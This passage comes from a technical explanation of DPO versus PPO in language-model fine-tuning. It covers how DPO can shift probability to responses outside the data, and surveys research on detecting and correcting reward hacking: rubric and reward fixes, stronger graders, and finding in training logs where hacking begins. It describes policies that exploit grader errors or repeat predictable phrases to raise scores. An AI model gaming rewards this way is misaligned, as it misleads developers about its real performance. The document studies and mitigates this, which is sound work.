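If a policy gives y₁ and y₂ probabilities of a and b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

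This reaches its minimum when b is 0, whatever the value of a. DPO's loss can therefore be at its minimum when the policy gives 90% probability to y₃, a response that appears in none of the comparisons. PPO can't give any probability to y₃, because the KL penalty would be infinite for a response with zero reference probability.

The difference between the methods depends on y₃ having a reference probability of exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and β is 0.5. The single comparison doesn't include y₃, so a fitted reward model could score it 2.7 above y₁. PPO's optimal policy for that reward would also give y₃ a probability of about 0.9. More generally, if every reference probability is positive and the reward model is unrestricted, any policy with finite implicit rewards that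 minimises the DPO loss is optimal for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well. DPO then has no extra solutions, so the theorem doesn't show that it has more bad solutions than PPO in realistic conditions.

DPO would also be unlikely to reach the policy in the example, because training starts from the reference policy. If the policy has one adjustable number per response and a softmax converts these numbers to probabilities, training on the comparison raises the number for y₁, lowers the number for y₂ and leaves the number for y₃ unchanged. When the three probabilities start at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, y₃ becomes steadily less likely. The probability of y₃ can rise temporarily if y₂ starts out more likely than y₁. For example, from starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it rises to 0.15 before falling towards zero.

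A neural network doesn't adjust each response separately, so the risk is greater than this calculation suggests. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting those errors. Rafailov and colleagues tested sequences of choices with a single preference pair. They fine-tuned the policy on the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC, and all three moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

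Fisch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion assuming that every reference probability is positive. They proved that DPO's loss still permits almost all the probability to go to unseen responses. In practice, PPO samples such responses, scores them and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO's loss never evaluates them. The theorem also covers only reward models fitted to preference pairs, so it doesn't apply to a badly written test or rubric.

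### Correcting a reward or a dataset

An explicit reward gives the developer something to inspect and change. Yoon and colleagues corrected the instruction-following reward by adding a second measure, ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the reference policy gives the response when it sees the request without the constraints. A response that ignores the request usually has a low ℓ. Simply rewarding a high ℓ created a new loophole, because the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases. They therefore capped it. With v as the share of constraints satisfied, the corrected reward is

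$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0\end{cases}$$

The limits come from two responses that the reference policy generates before training, one to the request with its constraints (ℓ₀) and one to the request without them (ℓ₁). The formula applies when ℓ₀ is no greater than ℓ₁.

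With this corrected reward, average response quality was 4.59, slightly above the starting 4.51. The constraint score rose to 34.6, compared with 44.9 without the correction. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, the corrected models beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the uncorrected models did so in 14. This is good evidence that changing the reward can work, though the models had at most 8 billion parameters and other language models did most of the judging.

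Using a stronger grader also helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, cutting the loss of overall quality on a seven-point scale from 2.26 to 0.95 points for medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science. They also found a way to decide when to stop training without outside judges. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the program measures how much less likely those responses are when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every main run, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked, whereas the weak grader's score gave no reason to stop.

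Several other remedies change the reward or the way training uses it:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising the same rubric.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training.
- *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits some responses and uses the results to correct the policy's updates. This reduced hacking and raised correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple one-step decision problems.

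Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study detection instead. They give a grader known biases so they can tell when hacking begins, then test whether an AI agent can find that point in the training logs.

With DPO, the developer can inspect the pairs before training, and they can't change in response to the policy. Xu and colleagues' safety experiment provides some evidence that this helps, since removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe made the DPO model safer and more helpful. But even a perfect check of the pairs can't show which responses outside the dataset the loss will make more likely. A developer can limit this effect by stopping early or changing the loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its variant, ε-DPO, reaches a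 higher peak than DPO. Fisch and colleagues' distillation method brings back an explicit reward model, and it helped most when the preference data were biased.

Preference comparisons are also a poor basis for an absolute limit, such as a minimum average benefit to a protected group, because they don't set a zero point for the reward. They can still support a requirement to improve on the reference policy by a given amount, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*.

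DPO can only react to behaviour that appears during training if it gets new responses and labels, as iterative DPO does. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy can exploit that model's errors too. In the previous section's experiment with flipped labels, iterative DPO performed far worse than offline DPO when the reward model was poor.
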